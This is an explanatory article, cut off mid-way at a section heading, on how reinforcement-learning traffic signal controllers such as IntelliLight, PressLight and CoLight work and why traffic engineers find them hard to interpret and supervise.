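# Interpretability of reinforcement-learning traffic signal controllers

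## How traffic signals are controlled and who supervises them

Traffic signals keep vehicles apart by giving green to crossing streams at different times. The signal controller, a device in a roadside cabinet, decides which stream gets green, and it has traditionally followed a timetable or a short list of rules written by a traffic engineer. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves through trial and error. In simulation, these networks often move traffic faster than the older rules, but their decisions depend on a large number of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot tell from the weights why a light changed or what the controller will do next. Interpretability researchers study how far a person can understand such controllers, by what means, and how much making them understandable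 adds to traffic delay.

### Lanes, movements and phases

A movement is a stream of vehicles crossing an intersection from an incoming lane to an outgoing road. Northbound traffic going straight on is one movement, and northbound traffic turning left is another. In *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) count eight movements that need a signal at a standard four-way intersection where right turns are always allowed. Many of these movements conflict, so signals give green to a set of compatible movements at the same time, called a phase. The eight movements form eight compatible pairs. In the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), however, a phase can be the timing unit for a single movement, and British engineers speak of "stages".

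A signal cannot switch green directly from one phase to a conflicting one. A yellow interval comes first, then an all-red interval while the last vehicles clear the intersection. Together they last 3 to 6 seconds, according to Wei and colleagues. Each phase also has a minimum green, which FHWA, the US federal highway agency, justifies by the time a stopped driver needs to start and get partway across. Pedestrians also need this time to finish crossing. Frequent switching leaves less time for green. A controller that gives ten seconds of green at a time and takes five seconds for each change loses up to a third of every hour to changes.

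### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control repeats the same sequence of phases for the same durations and changes plan only by the clock, for instance from a morning-peak plan to a midday one. Engineers work out each plan from past traffic counts. A classical method due to Webster gives the length of the full cycle. Without its safety margins for fluctuating demand, it reduces to

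C = N·L / (1 − V·h/3600)

where N is the number of phases, L the seconds lost per phase, V the hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase, added up, and h the seconds between successive vehicles leaving a queue. With two phases, 4 seconds lost in each, busiest lanes of 700 and 500 vehicles an hour, and one vehicle leaving every 2 seconds, the cycle is 8 / (1 − 2/3) = 24 seconds. The 16 seconds of usable green then divide 7 to 5. Where intersections stand close together, engineers also set an offset, the delay between the start of green at one signal and at the next, so that a group of vehicles meets a run of greens.

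Actuated control adds detectors, usually wire loops in the road surface, and fixed logical rules. In the fully actuated version, the current phase stays green until someone is waiting for another phase and either the current approach has emptied or the green has passed a time limit.

Adaptive control recalculates signal timings as traffic changes. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory and signal suppliers developed SCOOT, one of the two adaptive systems that dominate the literature. The UK government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) describes its three routines. The first runs at every phase change and either moves the switching time by 1 to 4 seconds or leaves it alone. The second runs once a cycle and shifts the offset in 4-second steps. The third runs every five minutes, or more often when traffic builds up, and lengthens or shortens the cycle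 by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, aiming to hold the busiest intersection in the region at 90% of capacity. Each routine compares the vehicle delays and stops it predicts with and without the change. According to the leaflet, SCOOT reduces delay by an average of about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans and 20% compared with typical ones, which lose about 3% of their benefit a year as traffic patterns change.

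SCATS, which the government of New South Wales developed in 1975, now runs at more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities, according to its *Who We Are* page. According to Wei and colleagues, it measures each phase's degree of saturation, which is the share of green time that traffic uses. If a phase has 30 seconds of green and no vehicle crosses during 6 of them, its degree of saturation is 24/30, or 0.8. Under a stored plan that gives the same phase 24 seconds, the projected figure would be 1.0. SCATS projects the degree of saturation for every phase under each stored plan and adopts the plan with the lowest total.

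SCOOT and SCATS are harder to follow than a timetable, but an engineer can trace any change they make to a measured quantity and a comparison written by a person.

### Max-pressure control

SCOOT and SCATS coordinate signals through central or regional computers. Max-pressure control doesn't need these computers because each intersection responds to data from its own detectors and those on adjoining roads. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1992 method for scheduling radio networks, which two groups applied to traffic in 2012 and 2013.

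The pressure of a movement is the number of vehicles waiting to enter it minus the number already on the road it leads to. For a movement from road l to road m, the formal version is

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σₚ r(m,p)·x(m,p)

Here x(l,m) is the queue for the movement, x(m,p) is the queue on road m for each onward road p, and r(m,p) is the share of vehicles on m that continue to p. The subtracted term is therefore an average of the queues on the next road, with each queue weighted by its share of the traffic. The pressure of a phase is the sum over its movements,

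P(phase) = Σ c(l,m)·w(l,m)

with c(l,m) the rate at which vehicles can discharge through the movement. The phase with the largest P gets green for a set period, and then the calculation starts again.

This example uses invented numbers for an intersection with two phases, north–south and east–west, and no turning traffic. All four movements discharge at the same rate, so c does not affect the comparison. For the road beyond the intersection, a count of vehicles replaces the weighted average.

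| Movement | Waiting | On the road beyond | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Northbound | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Westbound | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Eastbound | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The north–south phase has a pressure of 3 and the east–west phase a pressure of 8, so east–west gets green, even though 19 vehicles are waiting north–south and only 11 east–west. If a driver in the southbound queue complains, an engineer can point to the 10 vehicles blocking the road ahead. The engineer can also explain that with 4 vehicles on that road instead of 10, north–south would have had a pressure of 9 and gotten green.

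Max-pressure control has been proved to keep the queues in a network from growing without limit whenever any signal policy can, and it needs no forecast of demand. The proof assumes that roads can hold any number of queuing vehicles, that every turning movement has its own queue, and that turning shares are known and constant. The guarantee is weaker on real streets, where roads fill up and turning traffic shares lanes. In one field trial reported by Al Asif and colleagues, a variant based on travel times cut travel time by 4% compared with optimised fixed-time control.

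### Reinforcement learning at the same intersection

Max-pressure control scores current traffic conditions with a formula that a person chose, without using past data or predictions. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies what counts as a good result, and the program learns how to score conditions.

The state is the controller's input, which at the intersection above consists of the eight vehicle counts and the current phase. The action is the choice of north–south or east–west for the next ten seconds. The reward is a number the controller receives after the action, such as minus the number of vehicles still waiting. A policy is a rule that maps the observed traffic to the next signal phase, and training searches for the policy with the greatest total reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for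 every step of delay.

The Q-value of a phase is the estimated total future reward of choosing it in a given traffic state. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to putting learned signal controllers on the street, write it as

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ Pr(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state s′, averaged over the states that might follow, weighted by their probability. Suppose north–south has green now and γ is 0.9. Keeping it green leaves 27 vehicles waiting after ten seconds, and the best that can follow has a value of −210, so Q = −27 + 0.9 × (−210) = −216. Switching wastes a few seconds on yellow and all-red and leaves 29 waiting, but the best that can follow has a value of −190, so Q = −29 + 0.9 × (−190) = −200. The policy switches because the improvement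 over the next few minutes outweighs the two extra vehicles waiting after ten seconds.

Early methods stored Q-values in a table, but the table is too large to be practical even in this example. If each of the eight counts can range from 0 to 20, it needs about 38 billion rows for each current phase. Controllers such as IntelliLight, PressLight and CoLight therefore use a neural network to estimate the Q-values from the counts. A neural controller is a signal controller whose policy is a neural network trained this way.

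Controllers are usually trained with deep Q-learning, which *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) describes step by step. The program mostly picks the phase with the highest Q-value but occasionally picks one at random to try alternatives. It stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory, then draws a small random batch from it and adjusts the network's weights to bring each estimated Q-value closer to a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A second copy of the network supplies the next-state estimates, and the program updates this copy only occasionally because targets that change at every step can make training unstable.

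Designers influence a controller's behavior mainly through its reward. Performance is usually measured by average travel time, the mean time vehicles spend in the simulated network, but this works poorly as a reward because each vehicle's travel time depends on many signal decisions and is known only after all of them. Wei, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that researchers therefore reward something they can measure right after each action, such as queue length, waiting time or pressure. When a reward combines several of these, a small change in their relative weights can produce very different results.

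Developers train these networks in a simulator rather than from scratch on live traffic, because early policies are close to random. SUMO, the most popular simulator, is open-source and microscopic, meaning it models each vehicle's acceleration, braking and lane changes. CityFlow, built for reinforcement learning, simplifies the traffic and runs about 20 times faster. Results from either need some caution. Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026), in *sumoITScontrol*, point out that departure times and driver behaviour vary at random between runs and that many published studies rely on a single run, so small reported gains may be noise.

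In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller at one simulated intersection cut average delay by 11–32% across movements compared with optimised actuated control. It used the full phase structure of real American controllers. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no such controller in service on a real street, and the 2026 study lists remaining obstacles to field use, including how trained policies cope when demand changes.

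### Who supervises the signals

Here, an operator is the traffic engineer or control-centre worker who configures, monitors and can override signal controllers. Chen and colleagues describe a three-level chain that covers about 90% of signal systems in the United States. A traffic management centre at the top sets policy and configures the field masters. Each field master, a roadside computer, gathers traffic reports from a group of intersections, coordinates their timings and keeps their clocks in step. The local controller at the bottom runs the lights at one intersection and may make limited decisions of its own. A separate safety device, the signal monitor, checks the controller's outputs for conflicting or improper signals. A neural controller would have to fit into this chain alongside hardware of very different ages.

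The operator mostly sees information about traffic and equipment. Fresno COG's *Local Jurisdiction Public Works*, a specification for traffic centres in one Californian region, calls for speed, volume and detector occupancy data, along with camera images. SCOOT adds automatic fault reports, which go to the maintenance contractor even when the control room is empty.

Operators set the limits and priorities within which the automatic system works. In SCATS, according to AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, the operator fixes outer limits and the system optimises inside them. SCOOT gives operators more controls. They can give extra weight to a road that carries many buses, and set a saturation threshold beyond which the system holds traffic back on approach roads, so that the queue forms where it does less harm. An earlier Traffic Advisory Leaflet on SCOOT (1995)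 describes a "congestion importance factor" for each road, which the operator can change while the system is running. A higher factor makes SCOOT give more priority to keeping that road clear.

Overrides give coarser control: a SCOOT operator can impose a fixed-time plan or a prepared diversion, and a push button in a fire station can trigger a series of green lights for a fire engine. Otherwise, SCOOT runs without anyone's full-time attention. Operators seldom approve individual light changes, so they mainly need to understand a controller when they configure it and when something has gone wrong.

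### Reading a policy and explaining one

A readable controller is one whose complete decision rule a person can inspect as a formula, tree or short program. Max-pressure control is readable in this sense, and a learned policy can be too, if training only tunes the numbers in a formula of limited form. Ault and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between westbound and eastbound green. Their table has sixteen entries, one for each of four measurements (queue, approaching vehicles, waiting time and speed) on each of four groups of lanes. The westbound entries add up to 22.53 and the eastbound ones to 19.31, so westbound stays green. The main reason for the decision is the largest entry, 11.04, which is for the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. If the eastbound left-turn lane is too short for its usual queue, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue, and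 the light changes if the increase is enough to close the gap of 3.22.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained network's decision, produced by a separate method after training. Chen and colleagues cite a simulated-roundabout study that used SHAP, a technique that assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. Detectors further from the junction got higher scores, which makes sense because a queue that reaches them is long. An engineer may learn something from such scores, but the network still runs the signal, so editing a score has no effect on the control, unlike editing a weight in Ault and colleagues' formula.

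Public agencies are liable for drivers' safety and mobility, and Ault and colleagues expected them to reject control functions that nobody can interpret and regulate. Chen and colleagues added that an agency cannot judge whether a controller meets signal standards unless it can understand, or at least verify, the controller's decisions.

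## How IntelliLight, PressLight and CoLight decide, and why they are hard to read

IntelliLight, PressLight and CoLight are neural controllers published in 2018 and 2019 by overlapping research teams, with Hua Wei of Pennsylvania State University as first author on each paper. All three use deep Q-learning but differ in their inputs and rewards. Only CoLight's network combines full traffic data from several intersections.

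### IntelliLight

*IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for a single four-way intersection with two phases, east–west and north–south. Every five seconds, the controller either keeps the current phase or switches to the other.

For each approaching lane, the network receives the queue length, the number of vehicles and their waiting time. It also receives the current phase and an image-like grid that marks where the vehicles are. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of the grid, turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then combine this list with the lane measurements.

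The last part of the network, the "phase gate", sends the result down one of two branches, depending on which phase is green. The chosen branch produces the Q-values for keeping and changing the light. Wei and colleagues added the gate because a long north–south queue is a reason to change the light when north–south has red, but a reason to keep it when north–south has green. In earlier networks the phase was one input among many, and its influence could be too weak to reverse the decision.

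The reward has six terms:

R = −0.25·ΣL − 0.25·ΣD − 0.25·ΣW − 5·C + N + T

L is the queue length on a lane, D is a measure of delay (1 minus the ratio of average speed to the speed limit), and W is the waiting time of the vehicles on the lane. C is 1 if the light changes and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of vehicles that have crossed since the last action, and T is the total time, in minutes, that those vehicles spent on the approach. A phase change therefore lowers the reward by as much as 20 extra vehicles in the queue term.

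The controller first learned from a record of simulated traffic under a fixed timetable. It then ran the simulated light itself and kept learning, taking a random action 5% of the time. Some combinations of phase and action are rare when traffic is uneven, so Wei and colleagues stored examples of each combination in a separate memory and drew equal numbers from each. They called this a "memory palace".

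The traffic data came from 1,704 surveillance cameras in Jinan, China, which logged 405 million vehicle records in August 2016. Wei and colleagues replayed the traffic of 24 intersections in SUMO. Vehicles spent an average of 50 seconds on the approaches under IntelliLight and 85 seconds under fixed-time control. The next best method, at 65 seconds, was SOTL, a hand-written rule that changes the light when the number of waiting cars passes a threshold.

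### PressLight

A year later, Wei, Chen and colleagues, in *PressLight*, criticised rewards like IntelliLight's because researchers chose the terms and their weights by trial and error. They replaced the six terms with one quantity from max-pressure control. In PressLight, the pressure of a movement from lane l to lane m is a difference between two densities,

w(l,m) = x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m)

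where x is the number of vehicles on a lane and x_max the most it can hold. The reward is minus the sum of the absolute pressures of all movements at the intersection:

r = −Σ |w(l,m)|

If all lanes have the same capacity, vehicle counts can replace the densities. The four movements in the earlier max-pressure example had pressures of 2, 1, 5 and 3, so the reward there would be −11. Max-pressure control gave green to east–west, the phase with the higher pressure at the time. For each phase, PressLight estimates the discounted total of penalties over the coming minutes, and it picks the phase with the smallest total. It can therefore choose a phase with lower pressure now if its estimates show a better balance later.

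The network's inputs are the current phase and the number of vehicles on each exiting lane and on each third of every entering lane. An intersection with twelve entering and twelve exiting lanes has 48 of these counts. The controller can choose any of four phases in any order.

Wei and colleagues tested PressLight in CityFlow on artificial traffic and on six real main roads in Jinan, New York and State College, Pennsylvania. On the 16 intersections of Eighth Avenue in Manhattan, average travel time was 223 seconds under PressLight, 413 under max-pressure control and 471 under IntelliLight. On an artificial road, they kept the inputs fixed and changed only the reward, from IntelliLight's mixture to pressure. Average travel time fell from 200 to 160 seconds in steady heavy traffic, but only from 196 to 184 when demand rose and fell.

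### CoLight

PressLight's only information about the next intersection is the number of vehicles on the road leading to it. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also gives each intersection's controller the traffic data of its neighbours, and uses a neural network to set how much each neighbour counts from moment to moment.

CoLight uses one network for every intersection. If the neighbours entered it in a fixed order, such as east, west, north, south, no single set of weights would suit every intersection, because one on an east–west main road should draw mostly on the first two inputs and one on a north–south main road mostly on the last two. CoLight instead uses graph attention, which computes a weight for each neighbour from the traffic and then takes a weighted sum, so the order makes no difference.

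The calculation starts with the observation oᵢ at intersection i, which consists of the current phase and the number of vehicles on each lane. The network turns it into a list of numbers called a hidden state:

hᵢ = σ(oᵢ·Wₑ + bₑ)

Here and below, each W is a table of learned weights and each b a list of learned constants. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Next comes a score for how relevant intersection j is to intersection i:

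eᵢⱼ = (hᵢ·Wₜ) · (hⱼ·Wₛ)ᵀ

The score need not be the same in both directions. On a one-way avenue, the intersection upstream can matter a great deal to the one downstream and hardly at all the other way round. A softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ/τ)

The sum runs over the intersection itself and its nearest neighbours, and a lower value of τ makes the weights more unequal. With τ = 1 and invented scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The network uses them to blend the hidden states, and computes one Q-value per phase from the blend:

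gᵢ = σ(W_q · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·(hⱼ·W_c) + b_q)

Qᵢ = gᵢ·W_p + b_p

CoLight runs the attention step five times in parallel, each with different learned weights, and averages the results. Each run is called a head. Wei and colleagues found that five heads and five intersections, including the target, worked best. The reward is minus the total queue length on the approaching lanes.

Because all intersections share the same weights, the neural network doesn't grow with the number of intersections. Wei and colleagues tested it on 196 intersections in Manhattan, with traffic reconstructed from taxi trips, and on smaller districts of Hangzhou and Jinan. Compared with max-pressure control, CoLight improved average travel time by about 20% on the real-world data and 8% on artificial traffic.

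### Following one decision through CoLight

An engineer might ask why CoLight changed a signal in Jinan from north–south to east–west green. *TinyLight* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) counts the learned parameters (all the weights and constants) that CoLight needs at one Jinan intersection with twelve entering lanes, twelve exiting lanes and nine phases.

| Step | Result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
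| Turn phase and vehicle counts into hidden states | 32 numbers for each intersection | 2,144 |
| Compute the attention weights, five heads | 25 attention weights | 10,560 |
| Transform and blend the hidden states | 32 numbers | 5,280 |
| Estimate the Q-values | 9 Q-values | 1,353 |
| Total | | 19,337 |

For each intersection, the network receives 24 vehicle counts and 9 numbers that mark the current phase. With four neighbours included, it receives 165 numbers and performs about 103,000 arithmetic operations to produce nine Q-values. If the highest is −182 for east–west and north–south has −185, the light changes to east–west because its Q-value is higher.

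To find out where the difference of 3 came from, the engineer can look at the 32 hidden numbers that the Q-values depend on. Perhaps the 17th contributed most. That number is a mixture of other hidden numbers, which are themselves mixtures of vehicle counts from five intersections, so it isn't a queue or a waiting time. Training adjusted all the parameters together to make the Q-values more accurate, without giving any single parameter a meaning in traffic terms. Under max-pressure control, the engineer could point to 10 vehicles blocking the road ahead. CoLight's calculation is just as exact and repeatable, but no step in it corresponds to a reason like that.

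The engineer can still change one vehicle count and rerun the calculation to see whether the controller still chooses east–west. The answer is true for that moment, but it may differ a minute later with a different mix of traffic.

CoLight is tiny for a modern neural network, and some signal controllers are smaller still. Xing and colleagues counted 1,369 parameters in FRAP, a network that compares phases in pairs, and 162 in EcoLight, a network for intersections with very little equipment. SOTL has two, both thresholds on vehicle counts, and an engineer can read them because a person decided what each one measures. EcoLight's 162 parameters would fit on a page, but most of them connect numbers that have no assigned meaning. EcoLight's developers replaced the network with hand-made thresholds for use on real streets.

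### Interactions between inputs

Even if every parameter in a neural network had a name, the network would be hard to read because the effect of each input depends on the other inputs. An extra vehicle in a given lane may raise a phase's Q-value in light traffic, lower it in heavy traffic, and make no difference when a hidden unit's output is stuck at zero. In a weighted sum like the one Ault and colleagues used, an extra vehicle in that lane always adds the same amount to the score.

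The design of IntelliLight's network shows one such interaction, because the phase gate makes the network treat queues differently depending on which phase is green. The other interactions are hidden in the fully connected layers. CoLight's 165 inputs form 13,530 pairs, and the network can combine three or more inputs as easily as two, so an engineer can't list the interactions and check them one at a time.

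### What a Q-value leaves out

A Q-value combines predicted future rewards into one total, so it doesn't show how the queue changes over time. In the earlier example, the future after switching had a value of −190. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value could come from a steady queue of 19 vehicles that never clears, or from a queue of 100 vehicles that lasts for two steps and then disappears. An engineer would want to know which to expect, particularly if 100 vehicles would block the upstream intersection, but can't tell from the Q-value.

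In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that it can be impossible to recover the future events behind a Q-value. In their example, a program can reach the same best total reward by two routes. Both opening moves have a Q-value of 2, and you can't tell from either number which events the program's estimate was based on. They concluded that when several policies are equally good, no explanation method applied after training can reliably reconstruct the expected future from Q-values.

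Yau and colleagues address this by keeping a second record during training of the expected number of visits to each future state. When both the record and the Q-values are stored in tables that start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards reproduces the Q-values exactly. That guarantee does not hold with neural networks, although the method still worked well on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a simple taxi game. IntelliLight, PressLight and CoLight do not keep this record.

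An engineer could instead run a controller forward in a simulator, but this would show the consequences of a decision, not necessarily the prediction behind it. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack program on too little data, and it stopped drawing cards too early. The record of expected states showed that it did so because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating accurate games forward would have shown the true risk, not the program's mistaken estimate.

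Another option is to infer a controller's purpose from its behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how close a policy comes to the best possible policy for reaching a given outcome. A high score is evidence that the controller was working towards that outcome, such as an empty left-turn lane, but the thesis treats such conclusions as probabilistic.

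### Neighbours' hidden states

With CoLight, the reason for a light change can lie at another intersection. A queue that builds up two blocks away alters that intersection's hidden state, which alters the blend of hidden states and possibly the decision. These hidden states have no units and no counterpart on the street, so an engineer can't check them against a camera, as they could the vehicle counts that PressLight uses from beyond the intersection. Wei and colleagues also describe an optional second attention layer, which makes the reason harder to trace because each neighbour's hidden state then already contains information from that neighbour's own neighbours.

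Because the intersections share parameters, anything an engineer learns about the network applies to all of them, so there is one rule to study in Manhattan instead of 196. But the engineer can't fix bad behavior at one intersection by editing a parameter, because the edit would also affect the other 195.

### A reward that differs from the goal

The goal in all three papers is to shorten travel time, but the controllers are trained on short-term substitutes, such as queue length or pressure. The results for IntelliLight show that a substitute can fail to match the goal, so an engineer can't safely assume that the light changed because the network estimated that this would save time.

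On the Jinan data, fixed-time control earned a much better average reward than SOTL (−5.7 against −35.3), but vehicles spent longer on the approaches, 85 seconds against 65. Two versions of IntelliLight showed the same mismatch on artificial traffic. The basic version earned a slightly better reward than the version with separate memories (−3.08 against −3.27), but vehicles spent an average of 92 seconds on the approaches, against 38 with separate memories.

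The formula shows some of the mismatch. The T term is positive, so a vehicle that took three minutes to get through adds more to the immediate reward than one that took 30 seconds. This may encourage the controller to release vehicles that have been stuck for a long time, but it also rewards slow journeys. The waiting time in W resets to zero whenever a vehicle moves, so a driver who creeps forward every 20 seconds never registers a wait longer than 20 seconds.

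PressLight's reward is simpler, but it has its own oddity because it uses absolute values. Suppose 2 vehicles are waiting for a movement and 6 are on the road beyond. The pressure is −4, so the controller receives a penalty of 4. If four more vehicles join the queue, the pressure is 0 and the penalty disappears, although more people are waiting. On average, pressure worked well as a substitute for travel time in Wei and colleagues' experiments, where both fell together during training. But an engineer examining a particular light change still can't rule out that it improved the balance between lanes by making people wait longer.

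Two policies can also earn the same reward but differ in ways that matter in practice. Wei and colleagues imagine an intersection where traffic comes only from the north and south, and only during the first 80 seconds of every two minutes. One policy gives north–south green for 80 seconds and then red for 40. The other changes the light every 10 seconds during the quiet period. Nobody waits under either policy, so a reward based on waiting can't distinguish them, though engineers would prefer the first. IntelliLight's reward distinguishes them by subtracting 5 for each change, but only because its designers anticipated this problem.

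### Why a known reward does not reveal the rule

IntelliLight's reward fits on one line and is easy to read. It specifies which results count as good, but not which rule the network will learn to get them. In three versions of IntelliLight with identical rewards, run on the same artificial traffic, vehicles spent an average of 92, 38 and 24 seconds on the approaches. The versions differed only in how they stored their training examples and whether they had a phase gate.

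Even the same design can produce very different rules. When Xing and colleagues trained CoLight on the 12 intersections in Jinan, average travel time over ten runs was 857 seconds, with a spread of 451 seconds. Each run shifted the vehicles' departure times slightly, but fixed-time control varied by only about 2 seconds on the same traffic, so nearly all of CoLight's variation must have come from training. Knowing CoLight's architecture, inputs and reward was therefore not enough to predict whether a given trained copy would keep Jinan's traffic moving.

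### What the designers' case studies explain

Wei and the other developers knew they could tell little about a controller's behaviour from reward scores alone, and each paper includes some analysis of what its controller had learned.

For IntelliLight, Wei and colleagues charted a Monday and a Sunday at one Jinan intersection. On the Monday, east–west had more traffic for most of the day and usually got more than half of the green time, with a larger share around the peaks at 7:00, 9:30 and 18:00. On the Sunday, north–south was busier during the day and got more green than it had on the Monday. The charts are good evidence that the controller responds sensibly to demand over hours, but they don't show which rule it follows, since SOTL or a well-made timetable could produce similar charts.

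They also looked at individual changes from east–west to north–south green. Around noon and 23:30, a car waiting on the north–south road usually triggered the change. Around 3:00, when north–south had more traffic than east–west, the changes were "usually not triggered by waiting cars". Wei and colleagues attributed the difference to a preference for whichever road is busier. This fits the noon pattern, in which the light stays with the main road until somebody is waiting on the other one, but it doesn't identify what triggered a particular change at 3:00. The researchers explained the behavior only as a general tendency, even though the intersection had just two phases and they had access to the entire network.

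In the PressLight paper, Wei and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of a main road, that a policy which is optimal for the pressure reward shares max-pressure control's guarantee against endlessly growing queues. One version of the proof allows for main-road lanes that fill up, but it assumes unlimited room on the side streets. The theorem is a reason to use pressure as a reward, but it applies to the optimal policy. A trained network only approximates that policy, and nobody has measured how closely. The theorem also doesn't explain why the network chose one phase over another at a given moment, since many different rules can keep queues stable.

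The PressLight case study is more informative about behaviour. It simulated six intersections 300 metres apart, with steady one-way traffic at about 10 metres per second. Traffic engineers know that the best solution here is for each light to turn green 30 seconds after the previous one. PressLight arrived at roughly 30-second offsets without being told to, and split the green time 25 to 15 seconds, close to the ideal ratio. No other method in the comparison matched the known optimum. A test against a known answer is stronger evidence than a plausible chart, but such answers exist only for very regular traffic, and engineers would most want an explanation when traffic is irregular.

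### Do attention weights explain a decision?

CoLight's attention weights seem to give the most direct view of how any of the three controllers decides, because they come from inside the network. Wei and colleagues plotted them for several intersections. At a New York intersection with one-way traffic, the largest weight went to the intersection itself, and upstream neighbours had larger weights than downstream ones. At an intersection in Hangzhou, neighbours on the main road had larger weights than those on the side street. In a simulated grid, the weights rose and fell over an hour as traffic moved from one direction to another. Wei and colleagues concluded that CoLight picks out the neighbours that matter at each moment.

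The plots match what a traffic engineer would expect, but that doesn't make them faithful explanations, which show what actually determined the decision. An attention weight sets how much of a neighbour's hidden state enters the blend, but it doesn't show which vehicle count mattered or which phase it favoured. A large weight can also have a small effect. In a made-up example, neighbour A has a weight of 0.5, and its hidden state would shift the balance towards east–west by 0.2 at full weight. Neighbour B has a weight of 0.1, but its hidden state would shift the balance towards north–south by 3 at full weight. If we ignore the step that removes negative numbers, A contributes 0.1 and B contributes 0.3, so B has three times the influence despite its smaller weight.

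Language researchers have argued over the same question since Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify text and answer questions. In one film review, the network's attention fell on the word "waste", which seemed to explain its negative rating. Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same rating. They also compared attention with a separate measure of each word's importance, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. In networks that read words in sequence, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task.

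Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one. They also trained networks to produce misleading weights. A simpler model guided by these weights did much worse on three of four tasks than it did with the original weights, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered.

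Attention agreed with importance much better in Jain and Wallace's simpler networks (0.48 to 0.84), which process each word separately before attention combines them. CoLight also processes each intersection separately before the attention step, so it resembles this more favourable case. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test is to fix all the attention weights at the same value and see whether performance drops, since attention that a network doesn't need can't explain much. CoLight's developers ran a similar test when they compared it with an older network that treats all neighbours alike. The older network did poorly in New York and Hangzhou, which suggests that the attention weights help CoLight perform well, though the two networks may differ in other ways.

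Traffic networks are graphs, and Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied attention on graphs in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. They reduced the attention on one connection at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. On a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, the usual method of averaging attention weights across two layers predicted these changes poorly, with a correlation of 0.18. Multiplying the weights along each path to the target and adding up the paths raised the correlation to 0.85. With GATv2, a later type of graph attention, the same method reached a correlation of only 0.10.

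Shin and colleagues' correction doesn't affect a version of CoLight with one attention layer, like the one in Xing and colleagues' count, because each path has only one step. CoLight also computes its scores with a different formula from either type of network Shin and colleagues tested. But their method of checking would be easy to apply to CoLight. A researcher could reduce the attention on each neighbour in turn and record how often the chosen phase changes, which the CoLight paper doesn't report.

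Even a faithful ranking of neighbours may not help the person who reads it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and tested whether showing attention increased people's trust in a network and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even in these tasks. An operator who learns that 40% of the attention went to the upstream intersection still doesn't know why the controller gave east–west the green.

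Attention weights are more useful for finding faults. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great care in drawing conclusions from them, but notes that they can show when a network focuses on the wrong part of its input. If CoLight gave a large weight to an intersection whose detectors had failed, an engineer would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing how that weight affected the light.

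## Why operators are said to need controllers they can read

CoLight's parameters have no meaning in traffic terms, but that alone isn't a reason to reject it, since people routinely run machines they can't explain. Advocates of readable controllers have to show that engineers can't do some part of their job properly without reading the rule. Their arguments concern five tasks: checking a controller before it goes live, diagnosing faults, adjusting it to local policy, knowing when to override it, and answering for it to courts and the public.

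*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) gives most of these reasons in a short list of complaints about neural controllers. Engineers struggle to validate or troubleshoot what the network has learned. Authorities find its decisions difficult to justify, and drivers who can't tell how the signals work may grow frustrated, comply less and drive less safely. The paper presents these as known problems and cites no study of engineers or drivers.

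Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general version of the argument in 2019, with examples from criminal justice and medicine. She argued that a post-hoc explanation that matched a network in every case could replace the network, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, which makes it harder to trust in any. She concluded that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start. The argument is strong against summaries of a whole network, but weaker against a narrow statement about one light change, because an engineer can confirm that statement by rerunning the network.

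### Checking a controller before it goes live

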